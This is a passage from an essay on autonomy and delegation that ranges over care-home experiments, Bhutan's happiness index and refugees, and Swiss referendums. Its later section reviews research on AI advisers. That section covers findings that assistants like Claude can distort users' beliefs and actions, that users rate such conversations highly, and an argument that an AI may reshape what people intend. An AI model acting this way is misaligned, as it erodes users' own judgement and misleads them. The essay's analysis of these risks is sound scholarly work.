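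Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the same people for up to 42 months after the visits ended and reported the results in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978). The two groups that had benefited at first declined sharply, while the other two stayed more or less stable. One explanation they considered was that Langer and Rodin had encouraged residents to see themselves as capable, whereas the gains of Schulz's residents had depended on visitors who then left.

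This finding comes from a small number of frail people, so it may be due to chance. If it is right, giving people control and then removing it can leave them worse off than never giving it. The group in Schulz's study that controlled the visits could do so only while the researchers supplied visitors. A philosopher like Pettit would say that such control was never really theirs, and losing it may have hurt them even though nobody meant any harm.

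### When making the decision feels worse

In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar compared French and American parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it and gone ahead unless the parents objected.

In interviews afterwards, the American parents expressed more guilt, doubt and anger than the French parents. Many of the French parents were grieving too, but they were more likely to believe that the outcome was unavoidable. The comparison involved few families, and the two countries also differ in how doctors talk to parents and how people speak about grief, among other things. Botti and her colleagues therefore also ran laboratory experiments in which participants imagined similar decisions. Those who imagined choosing felt worse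 than those who imagined doctors making the same choice. The experiments remove the differences between countries, but imagining such a loss is limited evidence of how people feel when they suffer one.

Their explanation is that people who choose feel they caused the outcome, which makes a good result more satisfying and a terrible one harder to bear. When every option is terrible, choosing adds distress without any satisfaction to offset it.

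Yet when the researchers asked the American parents whether they would rather have left the decision to the doctors, all of them said no, Iyengar reported in a 2010 talk. A hedonist could answer that the parents were mistaken about what was good for them, and that the French system was kinder. On a desire theory, it was kinder only to parents who did not want to decide. The American parents may also have thought that making the decision was part of being the child's mother or father, however much it hurt. In that case, their distress came from doing something they valued, and it does not settle whether doing it was worth the distress.

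Many people don't want the final say in ordinary medical decisions. Wendy Levinson and colleagues surveyed 2,765 American adults for *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (2005). They found that 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Patients can want to be heard without wanting to decide, so a hospital that treats these as the same wish will either ignore their opinions or burden them with decisions they would rather leave to a doctor.

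### What people will pay to decide

Some economists have tried to measure how much people value decisions by putting a price on them. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz did this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Their method had three steps:

1. A participant could choose a project herself, along with how much effort to put into it, or hand both choices to a partner. She stated the least effort from the partner that would persuade her to hand them over.
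2. At exactly that level of effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Each alternative amounted to a gamble with known chances and payments.
3. Later the experimenters showed her the same two gambles with no decision attached, and asked how much certain money she would take in place of each.

A participant who cared only about money should have valued the two gambles equally. Most participants put a higher value on the gamble that came from handing over control, by an average of nearly 17%, because they had demanded that much extra before they would let someone else decide.

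In this experiment the person in control also affected their partner's earnings, so participants may have enjoyed having power over someone else or disliked being in someone else's power. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel tried to separate these motives in *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2014). They found that people mainly wanted to stop others from interfering with their results, and cared less about the act of choosing. This fits Pettit's account of freedom better than the idea that deciding is enjoyable.

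*The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), by Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot, describes an experiment in which the partner's interests played no part. Participants could make a series of simple choices for money themselves or delegate them. They delegated too rarely and earned less as a result. This held after the researchers accounted for how well participants expected to do, so overconfidence did not explain it. Participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money.

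These results measure how much people want to decide, not *w*, the number of points that full autonomy adds to a life. People can pay for things that do them no good, as Silverstein's imaginary smokers would. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that their participants got some psychological benefit in return for the money. This is plausible, but we can't infer it from the payment alone, since someone may keep a decision out of habit or because she would feel foolish if her delegate got it wrong.

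A better test would assign some people to decide and others to delegate, then compare how their lives went. Desire theorists have less need of such a test, because on their view the experiments are direct evidence that keeping a decision was good for the participants, especially since they knew what it cost. Even so, we can learn little about how much someone would sacrifice to run her own life from what she preferred when a few coins were at stake in an hour-long laboratory session.

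### Endorsing a decision and making it alone

Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and close relationships. Autonomy in this sense means acting willingly, for reasons one endorses, rather than under pressure. It differs from independence, which means not relying on other people and which the theory does not count as a need. A woman who depends on her daughter to manage her money is still autonomous if she is glad of the arrangement and agrees with its purpose. A man who pays his own bills because his father would sneer at him for asking for help is independent but less autonomous.

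This distinction answers the common objection that only Westerners value autonomy. In *Differentiating Autonomy from Individualism and Independence* (2003), Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs, some of which stressed the individual and others the family or group. In all four countries, people who followed customs because they agreed with them tended to report greater wellbeing than those who felt pressured to, including when the customs stressed the family or group.

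Later reviews found the same pattern in far more data. In *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (2018), Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia and found that autonomy was associated with wellbeing to a similar degree in both places. In *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (2024), Gavin Slemp and colleagues combined more than 800 samples from settings such as work and school. People who felt that others supported their psychological needs tended to report greater wellbeing.

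Most of this evidence consists of correlations between questionnaires. People may feel freer because they are cheerful, or pushed around because they are in a bad mood. The large number of samples therefore makes the association very secure but does little to show what causes it.

Experiments with children come closer to testing delegation. For *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Iyengar and Mark Lepper asked children in San Francisco to solve anagrams. Some chose the type of puzzle themselves, while others were told that the experimenter or their mother had chosen it. White American children did best when they had chosen, and Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had. For *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam studied Chinese children in Hong Kong and found that making the choice mattered less when a child was close to the adult who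 chose for her. But children who took part willingly were more motivated, whoever had chosen.

These results suggest that trust can make up for not choosing. They also make it harder to use the theory to protect people's decisions. Citizens of the World State endorse nearly everything they do, so they would get excellent scores on most of these questionnaires. Deci and Ryan can reply that conditioning is a form of control, but a questionnaire given to a contented Epsilon would not reveal it. The researchers measure something close to Gerald Dworkin's autonomy, not the continuing control over one's own life that Oshana required.

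### Which decisions people can give up

Delegation looks most harmful where staff take over everyday decisions from people who can still make them and want to. The care-home experiments are too weak to prove this or to show how large the harm is, but their results are consistent with the evidence on pressure and with what people are willing to pay. Giving people control and then removing it once they rely on it may be even worse, if Schulz and Hanusa's results were not due to chance.

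A fixed timetable seems fairly harmless if residents know what it is. It also seems fairly harmless for staff to make decisions that residents don't care about, which for most would probably include the brand of flour the cook uses. But staff have to ask residents which decisions they care about, since someone who doesn't mind which film is shown may mind who brings her tea.

People are often glad to let someone else make a technical or dreadful decision if they trust whoever takes it on. The French parents could object, and most of the patients who wanted their doctor to decide also wanted the doctor to ask them first. A hospital could offer to make the decision without insisting on it. Even that offer needs care, because a frightened parent may hear it as an instruction.

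Care-home staff often use methods that fall between asking residents and forcing them. In *Nudging in the nursing home*, carers told interviewers that they respected a resident's right to refuse care. But when asked about their successes, the carers mostly described getting residents to accept care they had refused. One resident always said no to a shower. A carer turned on the water without asking and began to wash her feet, and the woman said it was lovely. Another carer admitted that coaxing might sometimes "border on manipulation".

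A hedonist would approve of the shower, and a soft paternalist might too if the woman had forgotten what showers were like. The verdict under self-determination theory is less clear, because she seems to have endorsed the shower only after it began. The carer could not have known that she would. If she had wanted to be left alone, she would have had to refuse again without being asked.

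## Bhutan: a state that made happiness its goal and then introduced elections

Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom of about 765,000 people in the Himalayas, changed how the whole country makes decisions, whereas the care-home experiments involved a few dozen people and a handful of decisions. Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, made happiness the aim of government while he was an absolute monarch. He then gave up most of his power, although many of his subjects apparently wanted him to keep it.

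According to *GNH and GNH Index* (Ura, Alkire and Zangmo, 2012), a Bhutanese legal code of 1729 declared that a government had no reason to exist if it could not create happiness for its people. In 1972, the year he came to the throne, the king declared Gross National Happiness more important than gross national product. The constitution of 2008 requires the state to try to create conditions in which people can pursue Gross National Happiness.

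That is more modest than Mustapha Mond's programme, since the state provides the conditions for citizens to pursue happiness themselves. But officials still have to decide what Gross National Happiness consists of. In 2009 the first elected prime minister, Jigmi Thinley, distinguished it from fleeting, pleasant moods and said that lasting happiness came only from serving others, living in harmony with nature and realising the wisdom of one's own mind. This is closer to an objective-list view of wellbeing, with Buddhist items on the list, than to hedonism.

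### The king's decision

In December 2005 the king announced that Bhutan would hold its first national election in 2008. Parliament would also have the power to impeach the king, according to AsiaNews' *King promises parliamentary democracy by 2008* (2005). A year later, at 51, he abdicated in favour of his 26-year-old son, although the new constitution would have let him reign until he was 65.

*Some Impact of Democratic Politics in Bhutan*, an article in the Bhutanese Druk Journal, calls democracy a "gift" from the throne and says the king stepped down "against the plea of his people". The national broadcaster, BBS (2025), likewise attributes democracy to the king's vision, not public demand. Both accounts are admiring, and neither gives the proportion of Bhutanese who opposed elections. People living under an absolute monarch also have an obvious reason to say they want to keep him.

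The king told the crowd in 2005 he felt the people were ready to elect a government. Many later accounts credit him with a second reason, that a king is chosen by birth, not merit, so a country should not have to rely on getting a good one. Mill had the same worry about the successors of good despots. Both reasons are about how well Bhutan would be governed, and a king could accept them without thinking his subjects had any right to govern themselves.

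If his subjects were reluctant, the king overruled their wishes for what he took to be their own good, which sounds like paternalism. On Gerald Dworkin's analysis, it was paternalism only if it interfered with their liberty or autonomy. The elections gave people a decision they had not had before, but also ended an arrangement that many said they preferred. The drafters of the constitution consulted the public extensively, according to International IDEA's *Kingdom of Bhutan*, but the king did not hold a vote on whether to have elections. If he had, and people had chosen to let him rule while keeping the power to dismiss him, they would have been delegating decisions to him.

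Pettit would ask whether the monarchy can take back the elections it introduced. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that both the old king and the new one insisted the country would not turn back, but a kindly master could make the same promise. Parliament's power to remove the king is a better safeguard, provided that members would dare to use it against a man most of the country reveres.

Bhutanese voters have replaced the governing party at every general election since the first, so decades of royal rule don't seem to have left them unable to dismiss a government. Participation is weaker in local politics, where Mill and Tocqueville expected people to learn public spirit. In July 2026 only 2,928 people voted in the capital, Thimphu, according to Bhutan News Network's *Small fraction of voters decide leadership in Bhutan* (2026). That was 32% of registered voters but about 2% of the city's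 residents, many of whom cannot vote there because their official records are in another district.

### How the index works

Bhutan measures its progress with an index that has nine equally weighted domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, good governance, community, ecology and living standards. Between them they contain 33 indicators. The calculation has four steps:

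1. The designers set a threshold of sufficiency for each indicator. Ura gives the examples of an income of 1.5 times the poverty line, eight hours of sleep, and health that the person rates as "very good".
2. A person's score is the weighted share of indicators in which she reaches the threshold. Highly subjective answers have less weight.
3. Anyone who scores at least 66% counts as happy, and everyone else as "not yet happy".
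4. The index is the proportion of people who are happy, plus the proportion who are not yet happy multiplied by their average score.

*A Short Guide to GNH Index* illustrates this with seven people and uses the nine domains instead of the 33 indicators. Three people are happy and four are not. Suppose the four reach sufficiency in 3, 4, 5 and 5 domains. Their average score is 17 out of 36, or 47%, and the index is

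3/7 + (4/7 × 0.47) = 0.70

If one of the people with five domains gains a sixth, she counts as happy and the index rises to 0.76. If a happy person falls from nine domains to six, the index stays the same. A government that wants to raise the index therefore has a reason to focus on people below the six-domain threshold, as the designers intended, but it can take a good deal away from people above the threshold without changing the index.

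The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies calculated a Gross National Happiness Index of 0.781 from the most recent survey, in 2022, using 0.4808 + (0.5192 × 0.5789). The survey covered 11,052 people, according to *Gross National Happiness* by OPHI, an Oxford research centre that works on measuring poverty and wellbeing.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.781 |
| Deeply happy (77% or more) | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
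| Extensively happy (66–76%) | 32.6% | 35.0% | 38.6% |
| Narrowly happy (50–65%) | 48.7% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| Unhappy (under 50%) | 10.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% |

When the 2022 results came out, Asia News Network (2023) wrote that 93.6% of Bhutanese "report feeling happy". That figure includes the narrowly happy, whom the index's designers count as not yet happy. Without them, the figure was 48.1%. Neither figure counts people who said they felt happy. Earlier surveys asked people how happy they were, but according to the *World Happiness Report*, the index leaves those answers out.

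### What a vote is worth

Political participation is one of four indicators of good governance, along with public services, government performance and fundamental rights. The whole domain makes up a ninth of the score, so political participation can count for at most 11 points out of 100. Someone with no vote, no rights and no public services could still score 89% and count as deeply happy. Nobody could measure how many points full autonomy adds to a life, but the designers of the index had to give political participation some weight.

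If a happiness index counts political participation, a despot's subjects can never get a perfect score, but he can easily make up for the loss with better houses and schools. Something similar happened under elected governments between 2015 and 2022, when Bhutan's index rose although political participation fell. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) attributes the rise mainly to housing, income, schooling, services and literacy. The centre blames the pandemic for the fall in participation, and people who stayed away from meetings still had the right to attend. But the index would probably have risen even if they had lost that right.

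Designers of a happiness index who thought self-government essential could count only people with a vote as happy. That would classify every Bhutanese before 2008 as unhappy, along with most foreigners living in Switzerland. Alternatively, they could leave participation out of the index and report it separately. This would fit Kant's and Pettit's views better, since neither thinks literacy can make up for a people's lack of freedom.

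### Whose happiness

Another of the 33 indicators is Driglam Namzha, a code of dress and manners from Bhutan's Buddhist north. The Lhotshampa, who live mainly in the south, speak Nepali and are mostly Hindu. Their families began to arrive from Nepal in the late nineteenth century. A 1985 law tightened the rules on citizenship, and in a census that began in 1988, officials asked southerners for documents proving they had lived in Bhutan in 1958. In 1989 the government began to enforce the northern code on everyone, and schools stopped teaching Nepali. Southerners held large protests in 1990, and the authorities arrested many of them. By 1996 more than 100,000 people were living in refugee camps in Nepal.

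The government said that illegal immigrants had crossed an open border in such numbers that they threatened the survival of Bhutan's culture. It called the protesters violent "anti-nationals" and said the people in the camps had either never been citizens or had signed forms and emigrated willingly. Amnesty International reported in 1992 that security forces had arbitrarily arrested and tortured southerners. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Last Hope* (2007) that officials had forced many people to sign the "voluntary migration forms".

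The government's claim about citizenship is hard to believe for most of the refugees, though there probably was some illegal immigration and some protesters were violent. In a 2003 report, a joint team of Bhutanese and Nepalese officials classed roughly three quarters of one camp's residents as Bhutanese, but listed most of these as voluntary emigrants. So many farmers are unlikely to have freely left their land to live in bamboo huts in a camp.

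This happened about eighteen years after the king had made happiness the country's goal. He and his officials could sincerely have believed that a shared culture was part of the nation's happiness, which would have given them a reason to impose that culture on southerners. The index did not exist yet, so nobody expelled anyone to improve it, but it would not have measured the harm to those expelled, because it covers only people who live in Bhutan. In the example with seven people, expelling the two with the lowest scores raises the index from 0.70 to 0.82, although nobody's life has improved. A southerner with no interest in northern etiquette also loses points for that, because the designers decided that the etiquette was good for her.

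Mill's argument that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them fits this case well. But elections might not have protected the Lhotshampa, who were a minority, and the elected governments since 2008 have not brought the refugees home. Most of the refugees have resettled in North America, Europe and Oceania. Some of the protesters had called for a say in who governed them, which complicates the story that democracy was a gift nobody had asked for. In May 2026 the group Bhutan Watch opened an archive on what *Bhutan Watch Launches Bhutan Democracy Digital Archive* (Bhutan News Network, 2026) calls the country's "long struggle for democracy".

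### People who leave by choice

Many Bhutanese are now leaving by choice, often for Australia or Canada. Roy, in *Why Bhutan is about more than Gross National Happiness*, cites a 2025 estimate that 66,000 live abroad, almost one for every eleven people at home. The prime minister, Tshering Tobgay, told parliament that year that the government could not stop people leaving. If income was their only reason, he said, Bhutan needed jobs that paid about as well as those abroad.

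Emigration does not necessarily mean that Gross National Happiness has failed. People may leave a place where they are fairly happy because they can earn several times as much elsewhere, perhaps to support parents or pay for a child's education. The index is little help in judging this, because its income threshold is tied to the Bhutanese poverty line and not to wages in Perth. On a desire theory, emigration is some evidence that these people expect to get more of what they want abroad. On a hedonist theory, it matters whether they are happier there, which people often misjudge when deciding to move.

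Emigration is even weaker evidence about the value of elections. Most emigrants cannot vote in their new country, at least at first, so they seem willing to give up a say in government for higher pay. They might feel differently if they expected the new government to mistreat them. Unlike Mill's slave, people in Bhutan can leave, so staying is slightly better evidence that life there suits those who remain.

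### Does having a say make people happier?

Bhutan's figures cannot show whether elections made people happier, because the first nationally representative survey took place in 2008, the year of the first election. Switzerland allows a better comparison because its 26 cantons all hold elections but differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law.

In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored each canton from 1 to 6 for these rights and compared the scores with a 1992 survey in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life out of ten. After they adjusted for income, age, employment and other differences, each additional point on the rights scale was associated with a 2.8 percentage point rise in the share of people who were completely satisfied. The difference between Geneva, which had the weakest rights, and Basel-Landschaft,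 which had the strongest, was about 11 percentage points. Unemployment lowered the share by 21 percentage points.

Direct democracy might help people by producing better policies, or people might value having a say whatever the result. Frey and Stutzer tried to separate these effects by comparing Swiss citizens with foreigners, who live under the same cantonal policies but generally cannot vote. The increase was 3.4 percentage points for citizens and 1.0 for foreigners. They attributed the 1.0 to better policies and the rest, about two thirds of the citizens' gain, to the right to participate.

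This comparison is ingenious but weaker than it looks. When Frey and Stutzer directly tested whether direct democracy did less for foreigners than for citizens, the difference narrowly missed even their loosest standard of statistical significance. Foreigners may also benefit less from the policies themselves, since citizens can vote for measures that suit citizens.

A larger problem is that language may explain the relationship. German-speaking cantons average 4.7 for direct democracy, compared with 2.8 for French-speaking cantons and 2.3 for Italian-speaking Ticino. German speakers also tend to report greater satisfaction with life, perhaps for reasons unrelated to referendums. Frey and Stutzer checked for this, and their result held. Fischer (2005), in *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society*, repeated the analysis with surveys of 3,301 people from 2000 to 2002. Direct democracy was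 again associated with greater satisfaction, but the association disappeared when she accounted for language. In the 1992 data, it weakened but did not disappear.

Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) also used the newer surveys in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*. They found no robust relationship after allowing for language, and no effect within the language groups. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical method in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*

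The original finding could still be right if controlling for language hides a real effect. If German-speaking cantons adopted referendums because of their political culture, and the referendums then made people happier, an analysis that attributes every difference between the regions to language would miss that benefit. We can't tell from the data whether this happened, because most of the variation in rights is between language regions. The failure to find an effect within those regions is weak evidence against it.

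Even the original estimate compares people who have many referendums with people who have fewer, and all the Swiss citizens among them can vote their government out. The later studies therefore don't show that Bhutanese gained nothing in 2008. Having a vote may matter much more than having an additional one, especially to people whose government might otherwise expel them.

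## AI advisers: handing over everyday decisions one at a time

Bhutan changed who governed it through a constitution and an election, so everyone knew when it had happened. A person can hand over many of her decisions to an AI adviser without any event that marks the change. She asks it to plan the week's meals, which saves her half an hour. A month later it compares insurance policies for her, then drafts an awkward email to her sister, then suggests which of two jobs to take. Each time she has a good reason to ask, and she may well get a better result than she would have alone.

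A person might refuse to hand over forty decisions to an AI adviser at once, yet hand over all forty one at a time. She may want to keep running enough of her own life, but no single decision makes the difference between enough and too little, so she never has to face the larger choice.

Even so, she might look back at the forty decisions and be glad to be rid of them. But she may find it hard to take them back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would score 70 out of 100 at managing her savings and the adviser scores 80. After some years without practice, she would score only 50. The company behind the adviser then starts to favour banks that pay it, and the adviser's score falls to 60. She would do better to manage her savings herself if she could still score 70, but at 50 she is better off keeping the adviser. She could practise until she was back at 70, though her savings would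 suffer in the meantime. She is also less able to notice that the advice has got worse.

### Losing the skill

Some evidence that skill declines in this way comes from hospitals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had started to use AI when examining the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, but in only 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

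The drop is worrying, but the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of it. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it arrived, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have been paying less attention, which would be easier to fix.

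Losing a skill does not always leave a person with less control over her life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can't navigate by the stars but have GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on her values. A woman who relies on an AI adviser can probably forget how to compare insurance policies without much harm, as long as somebody independent checks the adviser, but she has lost something more important if she can no longer tell whether she wants a job without asking it.

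### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often this kind of dependence appears in real conversations. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, an AI assistant from the American company Anthropic, on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
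- her value judgements are not true to her own values;
- her actions do not fit her values.

Since a conversation seldom reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three counts. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" would be mild, regularly handing over significant decisions would be moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life would be severe.

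Anthropic published the approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Potential for distorting | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

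In a typical case of handing over actions, someone asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, received a complete message with advice on when to send it, and came back for the next one. Some people later regretted sending Claude's messages, which they felt did not sound like them. The researchers found signs of such misjudged actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice.

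Claude rarely had to push anyone. People asked it for verdicts and instructions, and mostly accepted them. Anthropic stresses this point and has an interest in doing so, but it fits how delegation accumulates. People also seemed to like the results. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got better ratings than average. Ratings were worse than average when people appeared to have acted, or judged someone, against their own values, but people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Approval is therefore poor evidence that a conversation did someone good, especially when it misled them.

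A company that trained its assistant on such ratings might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They had it score several answers to each of 360 invented requests that encouraged an assistant to take over. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones, so in this test ordinary training neither encouraged nor corrected them.

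Among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential became more common over the year. The researchers could not explain why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic studied its own product, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked there, and its models rated the conversations, which outsiders cannot read. The results are not especially flattering to Claude, which is some reason to trust them. The researchers also published their instructions to the rating model so that other companies could repeat the work, and the paper is included in the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale because it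 counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement, so the rates for severe cases are rough.

The study examined single conversations and did not follow people over time, which is a bigger limitation for understanding cumulative delegation. A woman could ask about supper on Monday, her sister on Tuesday and her job on Wednesday, and hand over most of her week in conversations that each rate as "mild". People who delegated their actions tended to return with each new decision rather than hand over increasingly serious matters within one conversation. At the extreme, some consulted Claude before almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. Researchers would have to follow the same users for months or years to find out how people reach that point.

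### Fulfilling intentions and changing them

A common standard for safe AI is that a system should do what people intend. Claude would pass it in most of these conversations, because people got the messages and verdicts they asked for. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that the standard is inadequate. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

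1. People's intentions have causes, such as upbringing, custom and the advice they receive.
2. An AI adviser is therefore one of the causes of the intentions that it serves.
3. It can bring people's intentions and their results closer together by changing either one.
4. Changing or narrowing what people intend will often be the easier way, so a powerful system will tend to do it unless its designers separately penalise the loss of agency.

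An AI adviser could satisfy more job-seekers if they all came to want the jobs that were easiest to find. They would then have something like adaptive preferences, even if nobody at the adviser's company had planned it.

The job-seekers might feel as much in control as ever. According to one theory that Mitelut and colleagues discuss, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares this prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the result. She can use this comparison to tell whether she moved her own arm or somebody else moved it, but not to tell where her goal came from.

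Mitelut and colleagues also simulated people who took advice from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. They report that the people's values could change drastically even when the AI had only a tenth or a hundredth as much influence as other factors. The simulation shows that small influences can accumulate, but not that they will among real people.

The fourth step is the weakest. A system has an incentive to change people's intentions only if its training rewards it for what happens afterwards. A program trained to answer today's question well is not rewarded for altering what the user will want next year. The argument is more persuasive about social media feeds, which Mitelut and colleagues cite, because companies design them to keep people coming back.

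As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose that designers measure a system's effects on human agency separately from how well it satisfies people. By agency they mean, roughly, the ability to predict what one's actions will do and to make changes in the world. They think AI systems will increasingly have to make this assessment, because people will not be able to foresee the effects of machines much cleverer than they are. This is awkward, since the woman would be relying on an AI system to tell her how far to rely on AI systems. They also concede in a footnote that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer and better for their wellbeing.

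One reply to their argument is that delegation can also increase agency, because attention is limited. Raz's hounded woman had no autonomous life because staying alive took all her ingenuity. A man who looks after his disabled mother faces a milder version of this problem if he spends ten hours a week on appointments and benefit forms. If an adviser took these over, he could retrain as an electrician or sing in a choir, and so do more to shape his own life than he did by filling in forms.

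This reply is convincing when people give up chores to make decisions they care about more, and less so when they hand over those decisions too. The man gains agency if the adviser fills in the forms and he chooses his own training course, but perhaps not if he also asks it which course to take and whether to leave his wife. Sharma and colleagues agree that AI assistants will greatly empower people in many cases, but their study did not measure how often, or what people do with the time they save.

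### Who defines flourishing

The high ratings for disempowering conversations illustrate a problem described in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). People may prefer flattery to the truth, and a quick answer to real understanding. An assistant that learns to satisfy these preferences can make its users worse off. But an assistant that overrides them for the users' own good is paternalistic, and its idea of their good may be wrong. *Positive Alignment*, which has sixteen authors, some of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, calls on designers to aim at human flourishing as well as at preventing harm. To do this, designers need a way to avoid both indulging users' preferences and overriding them.

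Laukkonen and colleagues use consent to distinguish guidance from imposition. A user may authorise an assistant to hold her to her longer-term goals, or have it simply follow her instructions. In imposition, somebody else defines the goals or enforces them.

Consent given in advance raises the same difficulty as a self-binding directive. Suppose a student tells her assistant in September to make her learn French properly, then asks it in November to translate her homework. The assistant must either set aside her earlier instruction or overrule what she wants now. Unlike a manic patient, she still has the capacity to decide, so a soft paternalist would give her the translation. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an assistant may resist a person's stated preferences but leave the question open.

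They are more definite about how to tell whether an assistant is helping. One measure they suggest is whether it gets the task done while also building the user's ability to do it alone later, or at least to check the work. A company that used this measure would have a reason to keep users from losing skills, which an ordinary satisfaction score does not measure. The measure would suit the French student better than the woman with the insurance policies, who does not want to become an expert.

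Laukkonen and colleagues argue that individuals and communities should define flourishing for themselves. They say a good life depends so much on local knowledge and personal trade-offs that any central definition ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They want citizens' assemblies, local groups that write their own rules for AI and let members leave, and a market in sets of values that people could add to a general-purpose model. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. In an experiment they describe, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Anthropic and recruited a thousand people to draft principles, and Anthropic then trained a model on those principles.

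Spreading this power around is safer than leaving it with a few companies, but communities can be paternalistic too. Bhutan's code of dress and manners came from a community in the north, and southerners suffered when the government imposed it on them. The homeschooling parent would choose for a child who has no say. A market gives people control only if they make their own choices. Most employees in Madrian and Shea's study kept the pension rate their employer had set, and most users of an assistant would probably keep its default values. The company that set those defaults would define flourishing for most users, much like the employer in a scheme of libertarian paternalism.

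### What the companies have published

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how they want their models to behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec, which first appeared in May 2024, as a set of priorities for settling conflicts between instructions from the company, developers and users. They describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, as relying more on reasoning about ethics than on prohibitions.

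Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. The constitution permits reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming, for example, Claude can just write it. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally give more weight to the user's autonomy than to their welfare.

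OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on not steering people. The assistant must have no agenda of its own and must not manipulate users or hide relevant facts from them. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting people's ties to the wider world, which discourages the assistant from fostering isolation or emotional dependence.

Neither company wants its assistant to run an informed adult's life against her will. Anthropic's test of reliance resembles an informed-desire theory of wellbeing, since it depends on what the user would think on reflection. Claude has to guess this, often from a few lines of text, and may guess wrong. OpenAI's rule against steering requires less guesswork but offers less guidance when a user wants the assistant to decide everything. Neither document limits how many decisions a person may hand over in total, and such a limit would be hard to set without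 being paternalistic. Both documents show only what the companies want their assistants to do. Sharma and colleagues' study is better evidence of what an assistant does, although the conversations it examined took place shortly before Anthropic published the new constitution.

### When the adviser has shaped the customer's wishes

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics seems to favour letting people choose for themselves. It shows that, under certain conditions, a competitive market produces a Pareto-efficient result, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. The conditions are that everything affecting people's welfare has a price or otherwise comes under the rules of exchange, nobody is powerful enough to set prices, and everyone could always benefit from a little more of something. An efficient result can still be unfair, since one person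 could own nearly everything.

To prove this, suppose some rearrangement would make one woman better off and nobody worse off. She must have been unable to afford her new goods, or she would have bought them already. For a similar reason, everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones. So the new goods would cost more in total than the old ones. But in a competitive market, the economy is already producing the most valuable collection of goods it can at current prices, so the rearrangement is impossible.

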